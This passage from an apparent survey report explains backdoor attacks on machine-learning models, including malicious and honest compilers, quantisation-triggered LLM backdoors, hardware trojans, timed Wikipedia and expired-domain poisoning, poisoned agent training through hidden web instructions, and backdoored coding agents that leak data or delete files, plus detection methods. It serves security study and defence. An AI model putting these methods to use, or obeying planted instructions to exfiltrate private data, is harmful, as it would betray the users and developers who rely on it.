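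The attack succeeded on 100 per cent of triggered inputs and left every clean output unchanged. Both results follow from the formula, because the program returns the model's own output when *d* is 0 and the attacker's when *d* is 1. A backdoor in the weights must share them with the model's normal task, which usually reduces accuracy or reliability somewhat. ImpNet can fail only if the detector misses a trigger or detects one that is not there.

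Clifford and colleagues describe three ways a victim could receive the backdoor. The victim could download a model that the attacker has already compiled, as people do when they install an app that contains a model. They could compile their own model with a ready-made compiler or online compilation service whose source code they haven't checked. Or the attacker could hide the backdoor in useful code, such as support for a new chip, and submit it to a legitimate compiler project. The first route is the easiest, but an attacker who supplies the whole model could also plant almost any other kind of backdoor. The third route requires getting the code past the project's reviewers, but it could reach victims who trust only official releases.

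ImpNet reproduces only half of Thompson's attack. It doesn't copy itself into later compilers, because a deep-learning compiler translates models, not other compilers. To get the same persistence, an attacker would have to infect the ordinary compiler that builds TVM.

### How hard the trigger is to guess

A tester could discover the branch if a test comment happened to contain the trigger. Clifford and colleagues therefore measure a trigger's entropy, which is the number of correct yes-or-no guesses that someone who knows the trigger's general style would need to identify it. If *N* triggers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *N* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible triggers.

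Their text trigger is a pattern in the spacing of a common word. The attacker writes a comment with seven "and"s at particular distances from one another, none greater than nine tokens. Clifford and colleagues count nine possibilities for each "and":

9⁷ = 4,782,969 possibilities, or about 22 bits

Seven words have only six gaps between them, so the true figure may be 9⁶, or about 19 bits. Either way, the pattern is very rare in ordinary writing. The researchers searched all of Wikipedia and didn't find it.

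However, 22 bits is little protection against a tester who knows what kind of trigger to look for. A filter that handles 1,000 comments a second could try all 4.8 million patterns in about 80 minutes. Clifford and colleagues accept that this much entropy would stop only a "casual defender". Using 26 gaps instead of seven would raise the entropy above 80 bits and create far too many patterns to try, but a comment with that many closely spaced "and"s would read oddly. The attacker could instead use the spacing between unusual characters that look like blanks. These fit into any text, but a website can easily detect them.

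Images can hide much more information. The image trigger covers a patch of 10 × 10 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker either changes each value by one step or leaves it alone. That gives 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits. A tester could never try all of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, and the change is too faint to see.

### An honest compiler and a malicious model

Chen and colleagues asked whether an official, unaltered compiler could turn a harmless model into a backdoored one. It can, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers that a computer can store near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

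(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both answers would be 1. A compiler changes the order of operations when it merges them or divides a sum among processor cores, so the compiled model rounds differently. The differences are usually much smaller than in this example. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* reports a calculation that should equal exactly 1 but gave about 0.99999994 on one Nvidia processor and 0.99999905 on another.

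Chen and colleagues define three kinds of equivalence between a model and its compiled version. Under semantic equivalence, both give exactly the same scores for every possible input. Decision equivalence allows the scores to differ but requires the same final label for every possible input. Observable decision equivalence requires the same label only for the inputs that somebody has tested.

Researchers compared three models with their compiled versions on 100 random test images each, using three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The scores differed slightly in every setting, by less than a millionth according to their figures, but the labels always matched. The tests therefore showed only that the original and compiled models chose the same labels for the tested images. An attacker can exploit inputs outside the test set, such as those containing a secret trigger.

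The attacker's difficulty is turning a difference of about a millionth into a different label. Many neural networks contain steps that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, a number inside the model is 5.000000 before compilation and 5.000002 afterwards. The attacker builds in a subtraction of 5.000001. Before compilation, the result is −0.000001, which becomes zero. After compilation, it is +0.000001, which a later weight of 1,000,000 can turn into 1. The remaining layers can then be trained to output the attacker's label for a 1 and the normal label for a 0.

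Chen and colleagues build such a model in three steps. They first adjust the trigger until it pushes some internal numbers higher than any clean input does. They then run the original and compiled versions side by side and search for a threshold that, as far as possible, only triggered inputs in the compiled version exceed. Finally, they retrain the layers after the threshold to minimise a sum of four losses:

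| Version of the model | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Loss with the true label | Loss with the true label |
| Compiled | Loss with the true label | Loss with the attacker's label |

The bottom row is the two-part sum that Li and colleagues used for an ordinary backdoor, and the top row keeps the backdoor inactive until compilation. When the researchers skipped either of the first two steps, the trigger worked about 66 per cent of the time both before and after compilation, so testing the original model could have revealed the backdoor.

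The attacker publishes the finished model and waits for someone to download, test and compile it. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image models with the compilers PyTorch, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. They also tried it on two kinds of text model.

| Task | Attack success rate before compilation | After compilation | Clean accuracy lost, in percentage points |
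|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 10 classes | 9.7–10.8% | 100% | 0.3–3.0 |
| Pictures, 100 classes | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% | 0.3–1.5 |
| Pictures, 200 classes | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% | 0.6–2.1 |
| Computer programs | 1% | 99% | 1–2 |
| Yelp reviews | 18–19% | 99% | 0–1 |

Before compilation, the attack's success rates are close to those of untampered models, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. The paper's summary gives the success rate after compilation as 100 per cent, which is slightly too high for some of the larger image models. The attack reduces accuracy, but a website that downloads the model has no untampered version to compare it with. The review classifiers are the most similar to a comment filter, and their trigger was an ordinary-looking sentence added to the review.

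The attacker doesn't always need to know which compiler the victim will use. One backdoor, designed for ONNX Runtime on the Intel processor, worked every time in all six combinations of compiler and hardware, although others transferred less well. An attacker can also limit the backdoor to one combination. A backdoor aimed at PyTorch's compiler on the graphics processor succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time there and about 11 per cent of the time, roughly chance, in the other five.

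### Near-ties in ordinary models

Chen and colleagues also tested whether compilation changed labels in models nobody had tampered with. They took the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. For each one, they started from 100 random photographs and adjusted them until the model's two highest scores were almost equal. If compilation then changed a photograph's label, they replaced as many of its pixels as they could with random values while the label still changed at least 80 per cent of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found natural triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

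These probably don't deserve to be called backdoors. If a filter blocks any comment with a score above zero, a rounding difference could let through a comment that scores 0.0000001, but the filter had almost no preference between the two labels. Any model that chooses the highest score will have inputs where two scores nearly tie, and the researchers searched for those inputs. The number 31 may therefore reflect how well the search worked more than how many of the models are vulnerable.

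A backdoor also needs a trigger that works on new inputs. In one of the paper's examples, 25,373 pixels could vary, so about half the picture had to stay fixed if it had the common size of 224 × 224. The researchers tested these patterns with random pixels around them, not on other photographs. The label also switches only between the two nearly tied classes, so an attacker couldn't use the pattern to get any label they wanted. By the definitions used here, the altered pictures are adversarial examples that depend on compilation.

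The fine-tuning results support this reading. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the planted backdoors on the two ten-class models from 100 per cent to 24 and 18 per cent, where guessing would give 10. But when the researchers searched fine-tuned models for natural triggers, they still found 88 to 126 in 1,000 tries. Fine-tuning can damage a planted backdoor, but a model always has some boundary between its labels, and two labels will nearly tie for inputs close to it.

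Such changes seem to be rare unless someone looks for them. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a statistical method for checking compiled models, reports a case in which the original and compiled versions agreed on all 10,000 test pictures but disagreed on about 6 in a million random draws, measured over 6 million draws. The same study tested an earlier version of that compiler with a real bug, which replaced one method of interpolating between pixels with a cruder one. The check rejected the buggy version on all 30 inputs tested, typically after about 1,000 draws.

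An attacker can also create a near-tie. The method in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* first trains the model until the two highest scores for a chosen picture are almost equal, while keeping the original label and changing the weights as little as possible. It then tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the model. Some have their weights in a different order, which would not change the result in exact arithmetic, and others have five altered bits. The search stops when one version gives the picture different labels on two processors. The method succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on pairs of processors that round differently, and the median model kept 99.8 per cent of its normal performance.

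This attack works only on inputs chosen in advance. Its success rate fell as the researchers added more pictures, and it was ineffective with more than four. A single step of fine-tuning removed at least 94 per cent of the planted faults.

### Compiled language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, created a reusable trigger for seven open language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The trigger had no effect until the victim turned on a standard method of running the models faster. Wang and colleagues first edited part of one layer so that the rounding difference would make some internal numbers negative in the ordinary version and positive in the faster one. Then, like Chen and colleagues, they trained on a sum of four losses.

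They tested decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a film review was positive or negative.

| How the victim runs the model | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| PyTorch's compiler | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs, which records and replays instructions to the graphics processor | 61.7% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 95.4% |
| vLLM, a popular system for serving models, with a backdoor designed for PyTorch's compiler | 55.3% |

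These averages need a baseline, because an untampered model may already give the attacker's answer when only two answers are possible. In a test about medical treatment, one untampered model gave that answer on every triggered input. The film reviews provide better evidence, because six of the seven untampered models never gave the attacker's answer. After compilation, the backdoored versions of those six gave it 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

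Before compilation, the same six models answered 80 to 100 per cent of triggered reviews correctly, so a tester who knew the trigger would have seen signs of the backdoor in some of them. The backdoor was also easy to remove. Training the later layers on a small set of clean examples reduced the attack's average success rate for each model to 2 per cent or less.

### A model that is harmless until compressed

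Quantisation gives an attacker much larger rounding errors to exploit. Reducing a model with 7 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but each stored weight can then have only 16 different values.

Suppose a tiny filter adds up three weights and blocks a comment if the total is above 1. Each weight is 0.34, so the total is 1.02 and the filter blocks the comment. If quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, the total becomes 0.9 and the comment gets through.

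An attacker can do this across billions of weights. In the method from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), the attacker first trains a model to be harmful both before and after quantisation, then trains the harmful behaviour out of the full-precision version without changing what quantisation will produce. In the small example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the attacker can change a weight freely within that range, and the training software moves it back if an update pushes it outside. The published model passes tests at full precision but becomes harmful again when users quantise it with their own software.

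Many of these attacks need no trigger in the input. *ReQOR* (2026), a proposed defence, treats quantisation itself as the trigger. It considers models that insert the attacker's content into their answers, refuse harmless requests or obey harmful ones. Researchers call these attacks quantisation-conditioned backdoors, although every user of the compressed model encounters the behaviour, with or without a secret phrase. A website that tested its filter only before compressing it would miss the fault, but ordinary tests of the compressed filter might find it.

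*Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the idea to GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on personal computers. The attack estimates the range for each weight from the difference between the original weight and the quantised one, instead of calculating it exactly. The researchers tested three models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. Insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points after quantisation, insertion of the attacker's content by 85.0 points and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points.

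*AGENTQ* (2026) combined quantisation with an ordinary trigger to attack a language-model agent. The trigger was in a tool's output, so the user never had to type it. The attack could make the agent call the wrong tool or pass the attacker's values to the right one. With the trigger present, it worked in 30 of 30 tries at 4 bits and in none of 30 at 16 bits, although the stored weights were identical. It never worked at 4 bits without the trigger. With only 30 tries, a true rate of up to about 10 per cent could still produce no successes, but the difference between 0 and 30 is too large to be chance.

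The attacker may not know how the victim will compress the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an insider who knows the compression method from an outsider whose backdoor has to work with several methods. The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) requires neither that knowledge nor control of the main model. The attacker publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user adds to a model to suit it to a task. A website's operator could start with a language model from a trusted company, quantise it with honest software and still acquire a backdoor from an adapter for filtering comments.

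### A backdoor in the chip

Thompson warned in his lecture that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels of a computer, and that one in the processor's built-in instructions would be "almost impossible to detect". In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor in hardware by adding a malicious circuit, known as a hardware trojan, to the design of a commercial chip for running neural networks. As the weights of a traffic-sign model arrive from memory, the circuit replaces a few of them with the attacker's. The model's file never changes, so it would still pass any check.

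A chip's manufacturer usually doesn't know which models its customers will run, so the attacker needs access twice. They first add an empty version of the circuit during design or manufacture. Once the chip is in use, they copy the model from the device, calculate which weights to replace and load the new values into the circuit. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that, for a car, this second step could happen during a routine inspection or through remote access.

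The chip has little spare memory, so the backdoor must change as few weights as possible. Replacing 30 weights enlarged the chip's circuit by only 0.24 per cent and did not slow it down. A trigger covering 6.25 per cent of the picture made the model classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78 per cent of the time. Replacing more weights raised this to at most 83 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as for the untampered model after quantisation.

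The researchers used a reprogrammable chip because it was accessible. They argue that the same circuit would work in mass-produced chips such as Google's, but they didn't build such a chip.

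## What does each attack require, and which have been seen in practice?

A commenter and a chip designer could each plant a backdoor in the website's filter, but they would need very different things to do it. The table compares the attacks described so far.

| Attack through | What the attacker must control | What they must know | Must they influence later inputs? | Where the fault is first visible |
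|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples | Little about the model; for clean-label poison, a similar model to calculate with | Usually, to insert the trigger, but not if other people write it anyway | The stored examples |
| Loss code | The code that computes the loss | The task, the model's likely design and the kind of data | As for training data | The training code |
| Example order | The software or disk that supplies the batches | Little in advance, because the malicious code can train a substitute model | Yes | A log of the batches |
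| Architecture | The model definition that the victim copies | To choose the answer, either which output means "harmless" or the trained weights | Yes | The model definition |
| Quantisation | The weights or adapter that the victim downloads | The likely compression methods | Often not, because compression activates the fault | Tests of the compressed model |
| Malicious compiler | The compiler or the compiled file | The input format and the desired output | Yes | The compiler's source code, or the compiled program if there is no source to read |
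| Honest compiler | The model that the victim downloads and compiles | Ideally, the victim's compiler and hardware | Yes | Tests of the compiled program with the trigger |
| Hardware | The chip's design or manufacture, and later the device | The finished model's weights | Yes | The chip's circuit |

### Does a later stage demand more access?

The first and last rows suggest that it does. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only insert documents into the corpus at random positions, with no access to the model's design, the clean data or any later training. Warnecke and colleagues' attacker had to access the chip twice.

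The rows in between don't follow this order. Apart from hardware, later stages require different access rather than more. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and the attacks through quantisation and an honest compiler need little more than that. Altering the loss happens earlier in the pipeline but is harder for an outsider, who has to get malicious code into the website's training software. A malicious compiler requires a similar intrusion into a different project, but less knowledge of the model, because the added branch returns the attacker's answer whatever the weights are.

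How much of the training attackers control matters more than the stage they attack. An attacker who only posts text can't choose the step size or how much clean data is mixed with the poison. Publishing a finished model lets the attacker choose both and test the backdoor before release, but the attacker then has to persuade people to use the model.

Some attackers can also succeed without access to later inputs. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor in a coding model that is triggered by the codebase a file belongs to. Developers supply the trigger whenever they open a file from that codebase, but the attacker does not control when the backdoor activates, as with the film director's name in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment.

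### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would change it.

Some image datasets are too large to distribute, or raise copyright or privacy problems, so their maintainers publish only an index with a web address and caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, and an image may have changed since the maintainers indexed it. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put a new image at the old address. The buyer can't change the caption, because it is stored in the index.

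Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale. Controlling 0.01 per cent of the 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, would have cost US$60 a year. US$1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05 per cent. Older datasets had more expired domains, which hosted 6.5 per cent of the pictures in one dataset from 2010 and 0.7 per cent of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. COYO-700M's makers took nearly a year to collect it, so on the day it came out, about 0.1 per cent of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than US$1,000.

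The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if requests from a single IP address covered at least 90 per cent of the pictures they controlled, and they found more than 800 downloads. Their server returned an error for every request, so nobody received a poisoned picture.

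They also tested whether an attacker who can't edit captions could do harm. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures from domains that would have cost at most US$1,000 in total to buy, then trained a model on the result. The attack made the model give one chosen picture the attacker's label 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter mark a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. Both were targeted attacks without a trigger, and the poison made up 0.00025 per cent of the dataset.

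Wikipedia offered a way to poison text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit at a random time would rarely reach a training set. But developers don't collect the live site. They use snapshots, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady rate, so an attacker could estimate:

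copying time for an article ≈ start of this snapshot + delay before the same article in the last snapshot

Wikipedia publishes the start time of its snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues report that an attacker could predict to the minute when an article would be copied. If the last snapshot reached an article six hours after starting, the attacker would edit the article, at no cost, just before the six-hour mark of the next one.

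Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded picture with a fingerprint of the original file. They also added support for the check to the most popular download program, which accounted for 77 per cent of the requests they logged. They told Wikipedia about the timing problem and proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators had time to undo them. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no fingerprints. A fingerprint also can't distinguish an attack from an innocent change. By 2022, about 175 million pictures in LAION-400M no longer matched the originals, but the researchers found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they examined.

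An attacker can therefore get some text into a corpus easily, but may struggle to get in enough for the attack to work. A few hundred timed edits would match the number of documents, 250, that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish. Hu and colleagues' main attack on agents used about 500,000 documents, and an attacker would have to place all of them on pages that the developer collects and keeps.

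### Three ways into an agent's training

To train an agent cheaply, a developer can record what a strong model, the teacher, sees and does as it carries out tasks, then use the recordings as post-training data for a smaller model, the student. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could use this process to make the student send users' private information to the attacker's server.

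The study considers a supplier who sells or shares poisoned recordings, a publisher who releases a backdoored model for others to fine-tune, and the owner of a website or tool that the teacher uses. The website's owner never touches the dataset but hides instructions in a page. The teacher obeys them, and the developer records the malicious action as a training example. Each attacker knows the format of the agent's observations and the actions it can take, but not the details of the developer's training run.

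Boisvert and colleagues tested these attacks on simulated customer service and on web browsing:

| Entry point | Attack success rate, customer service | Attack success rate, web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying recordings | 97% with 100 poisoned examples, added to about 4,000 clean ones | 99% with 454 poisoned examples, added to about 45,000 clean ones |
| Publishing a backdoored model | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
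| Hiding instructions where the teacher works | 100% with 200 poisoned examples among 4,000 | 92% with 1,242 poisoned examples among 54,000 |

In customer service, the attack's success rate rose sharply above a threshold: 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 produced 97 per cent. The wording of the trigger also mattered. In web browsing, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary words worked 98 per cent of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked only 8 per cent of the time.

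The result for published models is less general than it looks. The researchers planted those backdoors with far more poison, 50 per cent for customer service and 25 per cent for web browsing. The clean fine-tuning that followed used at most 5,000 examples for customer service. Souly and colleagues nearly erased a backdoor with 100,000 clean examples, so more clean training might have removed these.

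Hidden instructions on a web page can fool an agent even without poisoned training, an attack called prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tried the same instructions on the students before fine-tuning. The instructions worked 17 per cent of the time in customer service and 41 per cent in web browsing, so poisoned training appears to have added 83 and 51 percentage points. Part of that increase may have come from fine-tuning in general, which made the students much better at using websites and tools. A student trained only on clean recordings would have been a better comparison. To use this backdoor, the attacker also has to show the agent the full instructions again later, rather than just a short trigger.

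Filtering the recordings did not remove enough of the poisoned examples. The best of four screening models caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web-browsing examples produced by hidden instructions. That left more than 370, and 225 had been enough for some attacks to succeed when the researchers supplied poisoned recordings directly. In customer service, the model that caught the most poisoned examples found only 21 per cent of them and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

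### Publishing a backdoored coding agent

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and published models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the post, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how well a published model could do this.

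The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and has no further control over it. The trigger can be in any file or tool output that the agent reads. The trigger makes the agent delete the user's working files, leak every command the user types, or let the attacker connect to the computer. The researchers tested models with 4 and 9 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

They measured poison relative to the roughly 2,400 clean examples and paired each poisoned example with a matching one that lacked the trigger. If *ρ* is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, then:

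poisoned share of all training examples = *ρ* ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*)

At *ρ* = 50 per cent, the share is 25 per cent (0.5 ÷ 2). The next table gives the range of attack success rates across both models and all three behaviours.

| Poison relative to clean examples | Share of all training examples | Tasks similar to the training tasks | Unfamiliar code projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
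| 50% | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

When *ρ* was 10 per cent or less, the command-leaking backdoor sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never on unfamiliar projects. This casts doubt on how far the results in *Malice in Agentland* generalise, since those tests used the same kinds of task as the training data. A supplier who poisons 2.5 per cent of the recordings might get a backdoor that works in one online shop and nowhere else. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and behaviours. A publisher doesn't have the same problem, because they can use as much poisoned data as they like.

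Syros and colleagues also trained the agents to say in their written reasoning that they had noticed the trigger before acting on it. When these remarks were left out of the training examples, the success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95 to 1 per cent for the smaller model and from 84 to 0 per cent for the larger one. A user who read the reasoning might therefore notice the attack. Other researchers have trained models to hide such reasoning, but Syros and colleagues did not test this.

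The researchers write that a backdoored model can outperform the clean original, which would give people a reason to download it. This was true only of the smaller model, on one of two benchmarks. Planting the backdoor reduced its score there from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent, and a short round of reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.6 per cent, with the backdoor still working 96.2 per cent of the time. The larger model scored below the original on both benchmarks (36.5 against 40.9 per cent, and 47.3 against 54.3 per cent). It did better when the researchers excluded tasks that timed out, but a user would still notice those failures.

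An attacker who can write to a model's file may not need this many poisoned examples. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), another Microsoft team planted backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons, units that each compute one number inside a model. They chose rarely active neurons and set each to produce one token of the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. In a model with 8 billion weights, they edited seven neurons, using 23 recorded sessions to adjust them. The model then produced a short, harmless test command in at least 98.8 per cent of sessions with the trigger and in none of the sessions checked without it. Success rates on two larger models ranged from 51 to 99.5 per cent.

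The experiments measured whether the model wrote the command, not whether a complete attack succeeded. Still, they show how much someone could do with brief access to a stored model, whether that person is an employee, someone using a stolen account or an intruder in the software build system.

Attacks on published models can also be cheap. The Taiwanese report *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, July 2026) describes an experiment in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open model in an hour for less than US$100. The price is believable, since Syros and colleagues needed only one graphics processor to plant their backdoors, although they used four for the reinforcement learning. However, the price covers only making the model, not getting anyone to use it.

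The evidence is mixed for the further claim in the report's headline that larger models are more dangerous. In the customer-service test, Boisvert and colleagues' attack worked 47 per cent of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and almost always on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two model sizes they tested.

### Stolen passwords and altered models

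Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two threats from malicious files. A file can hide code that runs on the computer that opens it, or it can contain a model with a backdoor, in which case the file may have no malicious code. News reports may call both "poisoning", but several of the best-known incidents involved malicious code that stole information.

In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could receive the malicious package instead of the real one. It sent files and system information, including login keys, to the attackers. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The package ran on computers used for machine learning,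 so it could in principle have altered training code, but its known purpose was theft. In May 2026, a trending repository on Hugging Face turned out to contain malware, which also threatened the computers of people who downloaded it, whether or not any model had a backdoor.

The Miasma worm, a program that copies itself from one system to another, spread more widely. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, traces the attack on Microsoft to an account that the attackers had already used to contaminate one of Microsoft's software packages on 19 May 2026. On 5 June, they used the account's credentials again to add malicious files to a Microsoft project on GitHub, a site that hosts source code. When a developer opened the project, the files made common coding tools, including AI assistants, run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The worm used the stolen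 keys to reach more projects.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds, but NSFOCUS describes malicious files in only one of them. Across its whole campaign, the worm had affected more than 473 software packages, some with valid signatures, at over 100 organisations. NSFOCUS doesn't mention an altered model, but one of the disabled repositories was about fine-tuning language models, so the incident reached a project close to a training pipeline.

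Attackers reached Microsoft's AI software again in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of the company's library for building agents appeared on PyPI. As soon as Python started, the releases stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for systems that build and publish software.

Credentials like these could let an attacker change training code or replace a stored model. Thieves may see little reason to do so, since they can sell or use a cloud account immediately, while a backdoor is useful to them only if somebody deploys the model and the trigger appears. The incidents show that attackers can get the access that code poisoning requires, but not that they have used it to change a model.

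Some protesters instead try to make models worse in general. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, such damage depended on the poison's share of the corpus, so a small amount of text would achieve little. Developers also filter what they collect, so publishing faulty text doesn't show that a developer trained on it.

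### What missing figures can tell us

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned images, only one domain matched when they compared images by appearance, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M. The search covered only this method and these two datasets, and would have missed an attacker who had always owned the site hosting the poisoned images.

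The Hacker News reports that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the neuron-editing method. The report covers only that technique, which researchers had just published.

Neither finding gives the rate of backdoors in deployed models. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many models somebody checked and how often the check would find a backdoor:

expected discoveries = models checked × share with a backdoor × chance that the check finds it

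Suppose researchers check 1,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, with a test that finds each backdoor 5 per cent of the time. The chance that they find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the models were clean. It would be strong evidence if the test found 90 per cent of backdoors. According to Microsoft's February 2026 article, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary use is closer to the 5 per cent test.

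Credential theft is easier to discover than an altered model. Investigators can read a malicious package, and a thief who uses a stolen key may leave records. Theft would therefore probably be reported more often even if both were equally common. The lack of reported backdoors is some evidence against crude attacks that many users would notice, such as one that makes a popular model fail often. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger, which the attacker may not have used yet.

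## Can tests of the finished model reveal a backdoor?

An ordinary accuracy test is very unlikely to find a backdoor, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose the website tests its filter on 1,000 held-out comments, and one ordinary comment in a million contains the trigger. The probability that the test set includes such a comment is about 0.1 per cent. Even if it did, the backdoor would add only one error to the roughly 60 that a filter with 94 per cent accuracy would make anyway. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because many of the attacks described so far change it by less than a percentage point.

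A tester has to look for the trigger or for traces the backdoor leaves inside the model. The usual methods need the model's weights and some clean examples, but not the training data.

### Working backwards to the trigger

In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger of an image classifier. It relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. Making an untampered traffic-sign classifier read every sign as a speed limit should take a large change to each picture, but a patch the size of a sticky note may be enough if the classifier has a backdoor. For each label in turn, the method looks for the smallest patch that gives all the clean pictures that label:

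altered picture = (1 − *m*) × original picture + *m* × pattern

choose *m* and the pattern to minimise: loss on the altered pictures with the chosen label + *λ* × size of *m*

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The mask's size is the sum of these values, and *λ* sets how much weight size gets relative to success. The search follows gradients, like the search for an adversarial example, but it has to find a single patch that works on every picture.

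The tester then checks whether one label needs an unusually small patch:

anomaly index = distance of a patch's size from the median size ÷ (1.4826 × median of all such distances)

Suppose the patches for seven labels have sizes 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the smallest patch has an index of 80 ÷ (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4. Neural Cleanse treats a small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

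This comparison fails for a filter with only two labels. If the patch sizes are 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both are 40 away from it, so each has an index of 1 ÷ 1.4826, or about 0.67. Any two different sizes would give the same index, so the website would have to compare its filter with other filters instead.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small and works on every input. A faint pattern that covers the whole picture, as in the 2017 face-recognition attack, needs a large mask and may not stand out. The kind of trigger also mattered in a 2024 competition. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an entry that reconstructed triggers as patches and then used an image generator to make them clearer. People chose from eight options what each reconstruction showed. They recognised a clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time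 and a smiley patch 82 per cent. When the trigger was a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, they were right 5 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The entry still came second for average recognition.

Triggers are harder to find in text because words can't change gradually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. Testers of a language model also have no short list of labels to try, because the attacker could have chosen any text as the output.

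### Six years of detection contests

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the largest public test of such methods, a programme called TrojAI that started in 2020. Research teams received collections of clean and backdoored models, built detectors and submitted them for testing on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, covers rounds on images, text, malware detection, game-playing agents and language models.

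The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but in large models the oddities became too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction took much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

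The contests scored detectors by the probability that they rated a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One method reached 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files, and four teams scored 1.0 in a 2024 round on language models.

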